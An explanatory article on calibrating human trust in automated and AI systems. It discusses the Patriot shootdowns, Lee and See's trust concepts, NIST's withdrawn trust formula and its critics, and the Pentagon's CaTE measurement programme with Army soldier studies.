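# Calibrating human trust in AI through standards: the proposals, the objections and the tests they would need to pass

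## What is calibrated trust in AI, and what would a standard for it set?

Calibrated trust in an automated system is trust that matches what the system can do. Trusting it more than that is overtrust, and trusting it less is undertrust. The idea comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Researchers developed it decades before today's AI, in work on decision aids, process plants and autopilots. Public bodies have since adopted it for AI, and some have tried to write it into standards, though it is not obvious what such a standard would set.

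### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot is not AI in the current sense, but it has an automatic mode in which it fires unless a human operator stops it. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test military equipment, treats the shootdowns as a failure of trust. The system had an excellent reputation after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2003 it intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. By the paper's account, the operators had the means and the time to examine the two tracks, see that neither was a missile, and either hold fire or destroy the interceptor in flight. They failed to do so because the Army had trained them to trust the system and not to question unusual reports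 from it.

Testing justified less confidence in the system than its reputation suggested. Before the war, it had been tested against aircraft in a few live intercepts, some tens of tracking passes and hundreds of simulated flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported 9 missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Many of those flights had features that no test had included. Crews had learned to leave decisions to the software, which suits a heavy missile attack, but none came. A crew with calibrated trust would have let the system run during a missile raid but doubted a report of a lone missile in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

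It is debatable how much that doubt would have helped. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the Army psychologist who led the follow-up work on the Patriot crews, complicates the F/A-18 case. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before any shot. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready". The batteries were still in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. An Army board later decided that the director had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch, a finding that Hawley calls hindsight bias.

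The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The study puts most of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software. The Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe worked badly, and nobody had fixed the fault even though exercises had already exposed it.

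The crews overtrusted the system. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the Army's own chief of air defence artillery complained of "unwarranted trust in automation". But the Army had taught the crews to trust it, and a more sceptical crew would still have had only a minute to decide, using bad data.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The Patriot story involves what researchers call trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude (the crews believed in the system), reliance is a behaviour (they let it fire), and trustworthiness is a property of the system (it was good at hitting missiles and poor at recognising friendly aircraft).

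Trust is a person's attitude of being willing to depend on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This is close to the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which became the standard review of the subject. The definition includes stakes because nobody needs to trust a machine on which nothing depends. Razin and Alexander cite a count of more than a hundred definitions for trust in technology alone. Some define trust as a belief, others as an intention or an action, and some philosophers hold that trust is more than any kind of reliance.

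Reliance is the act of following a system, using it or delegating to it, whatever a person feels about it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. In their example of trust without reliance, an operator trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. Razin and Alexander cite experiments suggesting that people under stress will follow a robot into danger even when they neither trust it nor think it competent. It is therefore unreliable to infer what people felt from a log of what they did, or to predict what they will do from a questionnaire about their feelings.

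Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task, user and setting. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines it as meeting a user's requirements in a particular scenario, and calls a system trustworthy overall only if it does so in every scenario within its intended range. The setting can matter as much as the code. If air defence software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. Alongside alarms for nine real missiles, nearly a third of the total would be false. In a battle with 90 missiles and 41 friendly flights, the same software would raise almost no false alarms.

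Appropriate reliance means following a system when that improves the decision and overriding it when it does not. Overreliance is following advice that one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that one should have followed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a common cause of overreliance. To judge whether reliance is appropriate, an experimenter must know the correct answer, called the ground truth, and compare both the advice and the decision with it.

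Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI tool that names skin conditions from photographs is right for 80 patients in 100, and a doctor working alone is right for 60. The doctor knows both figures, so the trust is calibrated, but cannot tell which 20 of the tool's answers are wrong. Following the tool every time gives 80 correct diagnoses. Following it for a random 80 patients, to match the rate of reliance to the tool's accuracy, gives 64 correct diagnoses from the tool and 12 from the doctor's own judgement on the other 20, or 76 in all. The doctor can do better than 80 only by knowing something about when the tool fails.

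### From Muir to Lee and See

The research began with people who supervise machines. In 1987 Muir presented a model of trust between humans and machines, intended to help calibrate users' trust in computer decision aids, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). In later experiments on a simulated process plant, operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault with no effect on overall performance. In 1994 Lee and Moray added the operator's self-confidence as a factor and gave calibration its usual meaning, the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities.

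Three years later, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people use automation badly. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms, which occur when designers choose how sensitive to make a warning without considering how rare the danger is. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it. *Machine Failing* makes roughly this last criticism of the Patriot's developers.

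Lee and See connected the two lines of work by arguing that overtrust may lead to misuse, and undertrust to disuse. They cited examples of both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See wrote "may" because they held that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed the field nearly twenty years later and still found no single definition of appropriate trust.

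### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See described the fit between trust and capability with three properties. The illustrations here treat trust as an expected success rate to keep the arithmetic easy. This simplifies a good deal, because trust is an attitude and has no natural percentage scale.

Trust is calibrated when the accuracy a person expects from a tool matches its actual accuracy. If the skin tool is right 80% of the time, a doctor who expects 80% is well calibrated. One who expects 95% overtrusts it by 15 percentage points, and one who expects 60% undertrusts it by 20.

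Resolution, a term Lee and See took from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose 75 of the doctor's 100 photographs are sharp and 25 are blurred. The tool gets 72 of the sharp ones right (96%) but only 8 of the blurred ones (32%), for a total of 80. The doctor expects it to get 81% of the sharp photographs right and 77% of the blurred ones. That averages to exactly 80% over the 100 patients, so calibration looks perfect. But the doctor's trust falls by only 4 points between sharp and blurred photographs, while the tool's accuracy falls by 64. A doctor with good resolution follows the tool on sharp photographs and ignores it on blurred ones, where the doctor's unaided judgement gets 15 of 25 right. That makes 87 correct diagnoses, compared with 80 from following the tool throughout.

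Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Lee and See call the attachment to parts functional specificity, and the Patriot's record in 2003 illustrates it, though the numbers are tiny. Hawley counts 11 engagements, of which 9 hit enemy missiles, a success rate of 82%. The software labelled ten of the targets ballistic missiles and was right about nine. It labelled the other an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, but that target was the Tornado. A crew that relied on the overall success rate alone would have had no reason to treat the two labels differently. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army left this out of operator training, according to *Machine Failing*.

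Temporal specificity concerns change over time or between situations. Suppose the skin tool is right 80% of the time for eleven months, then a faulty update lowers its accuracy to 50% in December. Its average for the year is 77.5%, so a doctor whose trust follows only the long-run average will overtrust it by 27.5 points in December. Razin and Alexander expect such changes to be routine with AI, because many AI systems change after testing, some by learning and some by drifting away from the conditions of their training data. They conclude that a single round of testing is not enough.

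### Four things a standard could fix

A standard is an agreed document that fixes terms, test methods, requirements or ratings. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE publish standards. Compliance is usually voluntary unless a law refers to the document. Certification is a formal finding, often by an outside body, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Settling the vocabulary would itself be useful, and Razin and Alexander's first recommendation is a shared glossary. Beyond vocabulary, a "standard for calibrated trust" might fix any of four things, and people who argue about the idea do not always mean the same one.

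A standard could set a minimum level for the system's trustworthiness. For the skin tool, it might require at least 80% accuracy on the blurred photographs in an agreed set of test images. ISO 10218, on the safety of industrial robots, and IEEE P7009, on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, are of this type; Liebherr and colleagues list both as yardsticks for robustness and safety. Such standards don't address the user's state of mind. If people trust these products completely, the requirement makes the products more deserving of that trust without changing how much people trust them.

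A standard could specify the information that users receive, for instance by making the vendor print "96% on sharp photographs, 32% on blurred ones" where the doctor will see it. The doctor needs those two numbers to get from 80 correct diagnoses to 87. An accurate notice may well lower trust, and it should if the product is poor. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, which is one argument for not letting them choose the wording. A standard could also cover interface design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends common design criteria and standards, where possible, to reduce confusion and automation bias.

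A standard could set the method for measuring trust. Trust is usually measured with a trust scale, a questionnaire that turns a person's answers into a score. Researchers have published more than 60 of these scales, of very uneven quality according to Razin and Alexander. On one scale that Liebherr and colleagues list, people rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" from 1 to 7. On another, they estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be responsible. Scores on one can't be converted into scores on the other. Both groups of researchers want agreed and validated methods, and a US military programme has tried to build measures of calibrated trust. Without them, nobody can check a vendor's claim that users trust its product appropriately.

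A standard could instead state how much a user ought to trust a given system, and perhaps hold someone responsible for getting users to that level. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a step in this direction when it drafted a formula for a user's trust, but it later withdrew the draft.

Most existing standards deal with the system or with the information about it. The dispute is sharpest over measuring trust and setting its level, because both would apply a standard to the user's attitude. Attitudes do not always predict the behaviour that standard-setters care about. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, cautiously, that trusting people may be better at adjusting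 their trust to the particular machine. If so, a rule that lowered high scorers to a moderate score would have penalised the better monitors.

The right level of trust also depends on the situation. Under a mass missile attack, a Patriot crew should trust the automation a great deal, and Hawley warns that operators who supervise it too closely may not cope. When the sky is crowded with coalition aircraft, the crew should trust the same software much less. Hawley advises crews to build trust through experience and learn when the system needs extra scrutiny. A committee setting the right level would need a separate figure for each situation, and the crew would have to recognise which one it was in.

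## Can a user's trust be written as a formula?

The trust formula that NIST drafted and withdrew comes from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8332, 2021), by the psychologist Brian Stanton and the computer scientist Theodore Jensen. NIST was already working on ways to measure how accurate, reliable or secure an AI system is, but Stanton and Jensen argued that good results on those measures would not guarantee that people used the system. They wanted to know what leads a user to trust a system, and they hoped the answers would help large parts of the population accept a "promising technology". That goal differs from calibration, which sometimes requires people to trust a system less.

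### How the formula works

The model has a user, a system and a context. Trust depends partly on the person and partly on how the system looks to that person:

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

User trust potential is a person's general readiness to trust AI. The idea goes back to Muir, who noticed that some people used cash machines and others avoided identical ones, so the difference had to lie in the people. Stanton and Jensen suggest that personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with AI may affect it. They multiply user trust potential by perceived system trustworthiness, both measured from 0 to 1, to get the likelihood, also from 0 to 1, that the user will trust the system with the task.

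The second quantity is itself a product:

perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

User experience mainly means usability, such as how quickly people finish a task, how many errors they make and how satisfied they are. Perceived technical trustworthiness covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each contributes an amount, and the amounts add up:

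perceived technical trustworthiness = sum of (pertinence × sufficiency) over the nine characteristics

Pertinence is how much a characteristic matters to the user in this context. The user rates each one from 1 to 10, and dividing each rating by the total of all nine turns them into weights that add up to 1. Sufficiency is how good the system's score on that characteristic is, given what is at stake:

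sufficiency = measured value ÷ perceived risk

Risk also runs from 1 to 10, so an accuracy of 90% counts as 0.90 when the risk is 1, 0.45 when it is 2, and 0.09 when it is 10.

Stanton and Jensen liken the weighted sum to expected utility, the standard way of valuing a gamble, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The likeness is loose because averaging over a gamble's outcomes makes sense when only one of them will happen, whereas a diagnostic system has its accuracy and its lack of accountability at the same time.

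### The doctor and the student

The draft illustrates the formula with two imaginary users, a 56-year-old doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10, and a 26-year-old student using a music recommender, where the risk is 2. Stanton and Jensen invented all the ratings and measurements. They calculated only accuracy's contribution, which was 0.011 for the doctor and 0.092 for the student. The table below uses their figures to extend the calculation to all nine characteristics.

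| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Diagnostic system's value | Contribution (risk 10) | Student's rating | Recommender's value | Contribution (risk 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 | 9 | 90% | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 | 9 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 | 9 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 | 3 | 30% | 0.010 |
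| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 | 2 | 2% | under 0.001 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 | 2 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | 65 | | **0.074** | 44 | | **0.288** |

The recommender's score for user trust is almost four times the diagnostic system's, but only because the formula divides by risk. Before that division, the diagnostic system is the better product by its own user's weights, averaging 74% against the recommender's 58%.

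To get a level of trust, each total has to be multiplied by user experience and by user trust potential, but the draft has no numbers for either. It describes the doctor as risk-averse and Western, with low technical competence and high AI experience, but doesn't explain how to convert those descriptions into scores. Since both factors are at most 1, each total is the highest that trust could be. If the doctor scored 0.8 on each factor (an invented figure), her trust would be 0.047, or a likelihood of about 5%.

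The medical example also has mistakes in its weights. It gives 9 ÷ 65 as 0.1238 instead of 0.138, and 3 ÷ 65 as 0.07 instead of 0.046. The errors nearly cancel out, and the doctor's total with the printed weights is 0.073.

### What follows from dividing and adding

At a risk of 10, a perfect system scores 0.10. A music recommender that averaged 20% would score the same at a risk of 2. The figures also depend on an arbitrary scale. If risk ran from 1 to 100 and the doctor chose 100, a perfect system would score 0.01. Stanton and Jensen list how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency among their open research questions, so it would be unfair to read much into the absolute numbers. But the dependence on risk is more than a matter of scale.

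It is plausible that people trust a system less when the stakes are higher. In its announcement, NIST gave the example of two systems with identical scores, where users might trust the one that picks music but balk at the one that helps diagnose cancer. However, advising users to behave this way would often be a mistake. Suppose the diagnostic tool is right for 90 patients in 100, the doctor alone is right for 60, and their mistakes do equal harm. Higher stakes make the doctor's mistakes more harmful as well as the tool's, which is a reason to follow the tool.

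The draft's literature review describes an alternative, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations, which separates trust from perceived risk. In that model, people take a chance on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they see, so the doctor can think very highly of the system and still decline to use it on a critical patient. Stanton and Jensen report and agree with this distinction, but their equation lowers trust itself as risk rises.

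Adding up the nine characteristics causes a different problem, because a high score on one can make up for a zero on another. The doctor gives accountability the top rating of 10, since she will have to take full responsibility for the diagnosis, and the system scores 0% on it. Yet full marks for accountability would raise the system's total only from 0.074 to 0.089. A system with no accountability and perfect scores on everything else would reach 0.085, higher than a system that scored 80% on all nine. User experience is a multiplier, so a score of zero there reduces trust to zero, while a score of zero on safety does not.

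NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, instead says that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Read strictly, that would give both imaginary systems a score of zero, which seems too low for a music recommender whose listener hardly cares about accountability. But the chapter adds that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting, and that all of them rarely apply at once. It gives no formula and leaves the weighing to human judgement.

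The sum also responds weakly to any single change. If the diagnostic system's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, its total would drop from 0.074 to 0.068. A doctor whose trust behaved like this would have very poor resolution.

### Perceived and deserved trust

Even if the formula described people accurately and the doctor's trust really did come to 0.047, nobody could tell from that number whether she trusted the system too much or too little. Stanton and Jensen say explicitly that a system's actual trustworthiness affects trust only insofar as the user perceives it, and they set out to model that perception. Calibration also requires a measure of how much trust the system deserves, and a way to compare the two. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), which models how people judge AI systems, separates actual from perceived trustworthiness because people can sensibly accept or reject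 a system's outputs only if they have assessed the system accurately.

A tester could try to get the second quantity from the same equation by calculating the total twice, once with the scores the user believes the system has and once with the scores it earned in testing. The gap would indicate overtrust or undertrust. But the draft calls sufficiency a perception and then puts the measured value straight into the sum, so a doctor who thinks a 90% accurate system is 99% accurate gets the same result as one who knows the true figure. Even if this were fixed, the full formula would still multiply by user trust potential, and a doctor's general fondness for AI has no bearing on how much a particular system deserves her trust.

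The formula also fits poorly with the psychology that the draft reviews. Stanton and Jensen describe a task in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. Most guess "add two" and test only sequences that fit, so they miss the real rule, which is that the numbers increase. People whom the experimenters had primed to be distrustful were more likely to try sequences that broke their own rule. Distrust made them better at checking, which is what someone supervising a fallible machine needs to do. The draft also cites work suggesting that the healthiest relationships in organisations often combine high trust with high distrust. The formula can't express that combination, because it has a single number between 0 and 1 and gives a user who distrusts every AI system a trust potential of zero.

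### Comments from the public and the press

The most detailed criticism here is *AI User Trust Comments* (2021) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It proposes that NIST add "loyalty" to the characteristics, meaning how far a system serves the interests of a particular person or organisation. A diagnostic system might serve the hospital by keeping down the cost of care, or the doctor by protecting her from lawsuits, without necessarily being good for the patient. The proposal fills a gap in the draft, which relies on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model. In that model, people judge others by their ability, integrity and benevolence, and none of the nine characteristics corresponds to benevolence.

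Adding loyalty to the sum would make little difference, however. If the doctor rated it 10, her total would be 0.064 for a system with no loyalty to the patient and 0.077 for a perfectly loyal one. A system that worked against the patient could still get more than 80% of the trust score of a loyal one with the same technical scores. NIST would have had to change the structure of the formula, as well as the list, to give loyalty the importance that the Future of Life Institute attached to it.

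The institute also asked who counts as the user. The student chooses music for himself, but the doctor acts for a patient, who may or may not trust her, and the equation represents only one person. Its other comments were editorial. The draft lacked the table of definitions listed in its contents, so readers had to guess how terms such as reliability and resiliency differed. Steve DeLorey, a private commenter, told NIST that it was really attempting to manage "the process of cultural evolution".

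Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, attacked the whole approach in *Standard Evasions*, an essay in the magazine Real Life. Keyes objected that NIST was measuring whether users trusted AI without asking whether it deserved their trust, so the remedy for distrust would be to change people's perceptions instead of the system. The draft's stated interest in adoption gives this objection some support. But Stanton and Jensen meant their paper to complement NIST's separate work on the systems themselves, so the agency had not ignored whether AI deserved trust.

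Keyes's better argument concerns people who distrust a system because it works well. Keyes and two colleagues had interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The interviewees expected the assistants to follow their instructions, but worried about what Amazon and Apple were doing with their data. For them, greater reliability could make a product more threatening. The formula cannot represent this, because a higher score on any characteristic either raises trust or leaves it unchanged. Keyes also pointed out that many people have no choice about the software they use, for example when an employer tracks their work, so using it doesn't prove that they trust it.

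The essay is less fair about the two imaginary users. Keyes described the first as a middle-aged lady who doesn't use computers, and suggested that the model might rate her poorly because of her age and sex. In the draft, she is a doctor with a lot of AI experience, more than the student has. The draft also never states which ages or sexes increase trust.

In the trade press, Biometric Update's *NIST kicks off public discussion about creating trust in AI* called the report hard to read and trust "as unweighable as love". VentureBeat cited two experiments that bear more directly on the model. In one, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that misleading explanations could lead people to trust a system that secretly used attributes such as race or gender. Such explanations would raise the system's score unless NIST's measure of explainability penalised them. In the other, a team at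 IBM Research showed people an AI's predictions of strangers' incomes together with its confidence in each. The confidence scores increased trust without improving people's decisions.

### An illustration, then a withdrawal

Stanton and Jensen presented the equation as provisional. They first write trust as an unspecified function of the user and the perceived system, and introduce multiplication only "for illustrative purposes". They warn against taking the resulting probability literally. They also concede that people with high trust potential may see systems as more trustworthy, in which case the two factors are not independent and multiplying them would count the same disposition twice. The draft ends with seven open questions, including what trust potential consists of. In the announcement, Stanton called the equation a proposed model based on other people's research, and asked for ideas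 about how scientists might test it. On its comment page, NIST described the equation as a way to illustrate what the factors contribute.

This answers many of the complaints about particular numbers. But without the arithmetic, the model amounts to the claim that trust depends on the person and on how the system appears to that person, which is less of a theory than the equations suggest. Critics also had some reason to take the model for a measuring tool, because NIST had headed its announcement "NIST Proposes Method for Evaluating User Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems".

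The specific version is at least precise enough that we could learn something by showing it was wrong. It predicts that, all else equal, someone who rates the risk at 10 will trust a system one-fifth as much as someone who rates it at 2. Testing this would require a scale that measures ratios of trust, and the draft did not supply one.

NIST took comments until 30 July 2021 and promised that the authors would review all of them before publishing a final version. Instead, it withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023. The notice on the cover includes the date and the words "effective immediately", but no reason or replacement. Attributing the withdrawal to the critics, or to the Risk Management Framework that NIST published the same year, would be a guess.

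The agency now keeps the old project page for historical purposes and describes the project as a foundation for its newer research on measuring trust. NIST's *Human-Centered SI* page summarises that research ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI). The group tested existing trust questionnaires on federal employees and members of the public, then used the findings to write questions for field tests in ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses AI applications in regular use. The wider group has since drafted TEVV-Athlon, a framework for designing such assessments.

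## What did the US military's calibrated-trust programme measure?

NIST tried to calculate a user's trust from ratings, whereas the Pentagon set out to measure it in the people who would use the equipment. In 2023, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. There were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems", according to the university's announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE would develop ways to gather evidence that a system was safe and reliable, and measures to determine "calibrated levels of trust".

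CaTE defines calibrated trust as a process of working toward an ideal state in which a person's trust in a machine is appropriate to its strengths and weaknesses. This is close to Lee and See's idea, but it leaves out how much trust is appropriate and how a tester would check.

### The plan

CaTE started as a pilot with about $20 million to last through the 2024 fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, hoped to continue the work in the 2025 budget. She wanted standards that companies could follow when they sold systems to the military. Researchers would begin with table-top exercises and use what they learned to design simulations.

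In the slides *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, Sablon (2025) said the centre should produce a framework of metrics, experiments with soldiers, and degree and certification programmes for people who test AI. Her office would expand this and its other projects "as funding allows".

It was not entirely clear whether the Pentagon wanted soldiers' trust to be accurate or just higher. The two aims conflict when a drone often misses, because soldiers ought to trust it less. Sablon put CaTE under the heading "Pushing towards Warfighter Trust", and the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI included an aim to "ensure warfighter trust".

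### Advice to military testers

Razin and Alexander advised military testers not to treat maximum trust as the goal. Their civilian example is Tesla, the company people trusted most in early 2022 to develop safe self-driving cars. They blame overtrust for many of the crashes that followed. Their evidence is limited, because Tesla's 91% share of crashes involving self-driving features partly reflects how many of its cars have them.

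Razin and Alexander also argue that no single level of trust or type of evidence suits everybody. An operator needs to know what a system is for and when it can be expected to work, but not exactly how it works. A developmental tester, who examines the system while engineers are still building it, needs to see more of the algorithm. Members of the public may care more about whether the system is fair. Razin and Alexander therefore say that operational tests must include the people who will operate the system and give them enough time with it for trust to develop.

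They want testers to measure trust repeatedly, because both people and systems change. Most users assume that a new machine will work as advertised, so they often begin by trusting it too much. A serious failure may then permanently put them off using it. It can also lower their trust in parts of the system that had nothing to do with the failure, an effect known as contagion. Soldiers' answers to a questionnaire after a sales demonstration may therefore be a poor guide to how much they will trust the system after a month in the field.

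Razin and Alexander recommend combining questionnaires with observations of behaviour and physiological measurements, since a questionnaire captures only what people are conscious of. Testers can use a scale that gives one overall score to find out whether someone trusts a system, but to find out why, they need a scale that separates, for instance, confidence in the system's competence from confidence that it will follow the rules. Short scales suit repeated use during a task, while long ones work better before and after it, although too many questions tire people and make their answers less reliable.

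### Six events with soldiers

The Army did much of the measuring. As part of CaTE, a laboratory at its Armaments Center in New Jersey studied trust in armed robots and drones. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers in total, most of them infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questionnaires |
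|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Played through two missions without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems in live drops, handled the equipment and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | After using them |
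| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks; 11 of them operated the armed drone | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Took part in platoon exercises with a four-legged robot and AI mission planning | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone; 6 used an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, and after hands-on use |

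The events where trust was measured differed widely in how closely they resembled real use. In the table-top exercise, a retired general led the soldiers through two missions called "Conduct an Attack" and "Seize a Foothold". The soldiers had four armed robots and five armed drones in the 2030 version, and eight and ten in the 2040 version. They only imagined using this equipment, so their ratings reflected expectations more than experience.

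The virtual environment allowed a closer comparison. Its designers reused the terrain and scenarios of the table-top exercise and added difficulties and mistakes from the earlier exercises. The researchers recorded how well the soldiers performed and how much they relied on the equipment, then gave them trust questionnaires. They also wanted to find out how trust would change with the weapons' level of autonomy.

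For the force-on-force exercise, researchers lived alongside the soldiers for a month. They attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, put body cameras on operators, and filmed the soldiers as they planned missions, fought and discussed the results. From the recordings, they could check whether a soldier who reported trusting the drone sent it ahead or kept checking on it. By repeating the questionnaires, they could track whether training raised trust and whether the missions then lowered it.

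The live-fire event came closest to an experiment on calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups, and the drone succeeded more often for some groups than for others. If trust follows performance, soldiers whose drone succeeded more often should have trusted it more by the end. But the groups were small, with six soldiers each if the researchers divided them equally, so one or two unusually trusting people could have changed a group's average a lot.

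The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to align its sights and finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones "an important data point" on soldiers' trust, but it also makes the experiment harder to interpret. A soldier whose drone hit every target and then broke has reason to trust its aim but not its construction, and a single trust score would combine those two judgements.

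### A questionnaire for the battlefield

The laboratory wrote its own trust scale because it thought the existing ones were too general for combat. Researchers had tested those mostly on civilians, or on young military personnel with little soldiering experience. The team worked with experts at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to write questions that asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy". The questions covered tasks where a mistake could kill someone, such as staying hidden, providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. Some used a scale from 1 to 5, some were true or false, and others required a short written answer.

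The team ran a factor analysis on the answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event to check what the questions measured. This method identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If soldiers who agree that a drone follows the mission plan also tend to agree that it works properly, both answers may reflect one underlying opinion, called a factor. Researchers then read the questions in each group and try to work out what that opinion is.

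The researchers found four factors. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth puzzled them because it contained positive questions about trust that had negative loadings. A loading measures how closely a question is related to a factor, and a negative one means that people who agree with the question score lower on the factor.

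A minus sign alone may be harmless, because the direction of a factor is arbitrary. If all its questions have negative loadings, an analyst can reverse the signs and get an ordinary trust factor. The problem is more serious if positive trust questions load in the opposite direction from questions that should load the same way. The paper doesn't give the loadings, so readers can't tell which happened.

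Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that part of the problem was a few questions that were confusing or double-barrelled, meaning that they asked about two things at once. To take an invented example, a soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous has no good answer to "Is the drone accurate and safe?" The sample may also have contributed. The three events involved at most 67 soldiers, which is few for a factor analysis, and repeated questionnaires from the same soldier add less information than answers from new people.

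The team planned to use established scales alongside its own, so the trust data may still be usable, although the team had found the established scales too general for the battlefield.

### Trust without a comparison

The published paper contains no comparison of soldiers' trust with the systems' measured performance. It also omits average trust scores and the drone's success rate in each live-fire group, so it provides no evidence on whether these soldiers trusted the weapons too much or too little. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still collecting and analysing data, and presented the paper as an overview of their methods.

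Comparing the three live-fire groups could at least test resolution, meaning how much trust changes when performance does. Suppose, using invented figures, that the drone hit 90% of targets for one group, 60% for another and 30% for the last, and that average trust was 4.2, 4.0 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The soldiers' trust would have barely responded to a very large difference in performance.

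Calibration is harder to test, because a score of 4.0 on the scale doesn't correspond to a particular hit rate. The researchers could instead ask soldiers to predict how many targets the drone would hit, or check whether soldiers relied on the drone appropriately. The second approach might be possible in the virtual environment, where the team recorded both performance and reliance.

### Guidance and an uncertain future

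In April 2025, CaTE published a guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of research notes. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote it for teams that develop and test such weapons, with recommendations on both the system's trustworthiness and its operator's trust. The guidebook treats the weapon's properties as inputs to the operator's trust. This is reasonable, but a team also has to measure whether operators have understood those properties.

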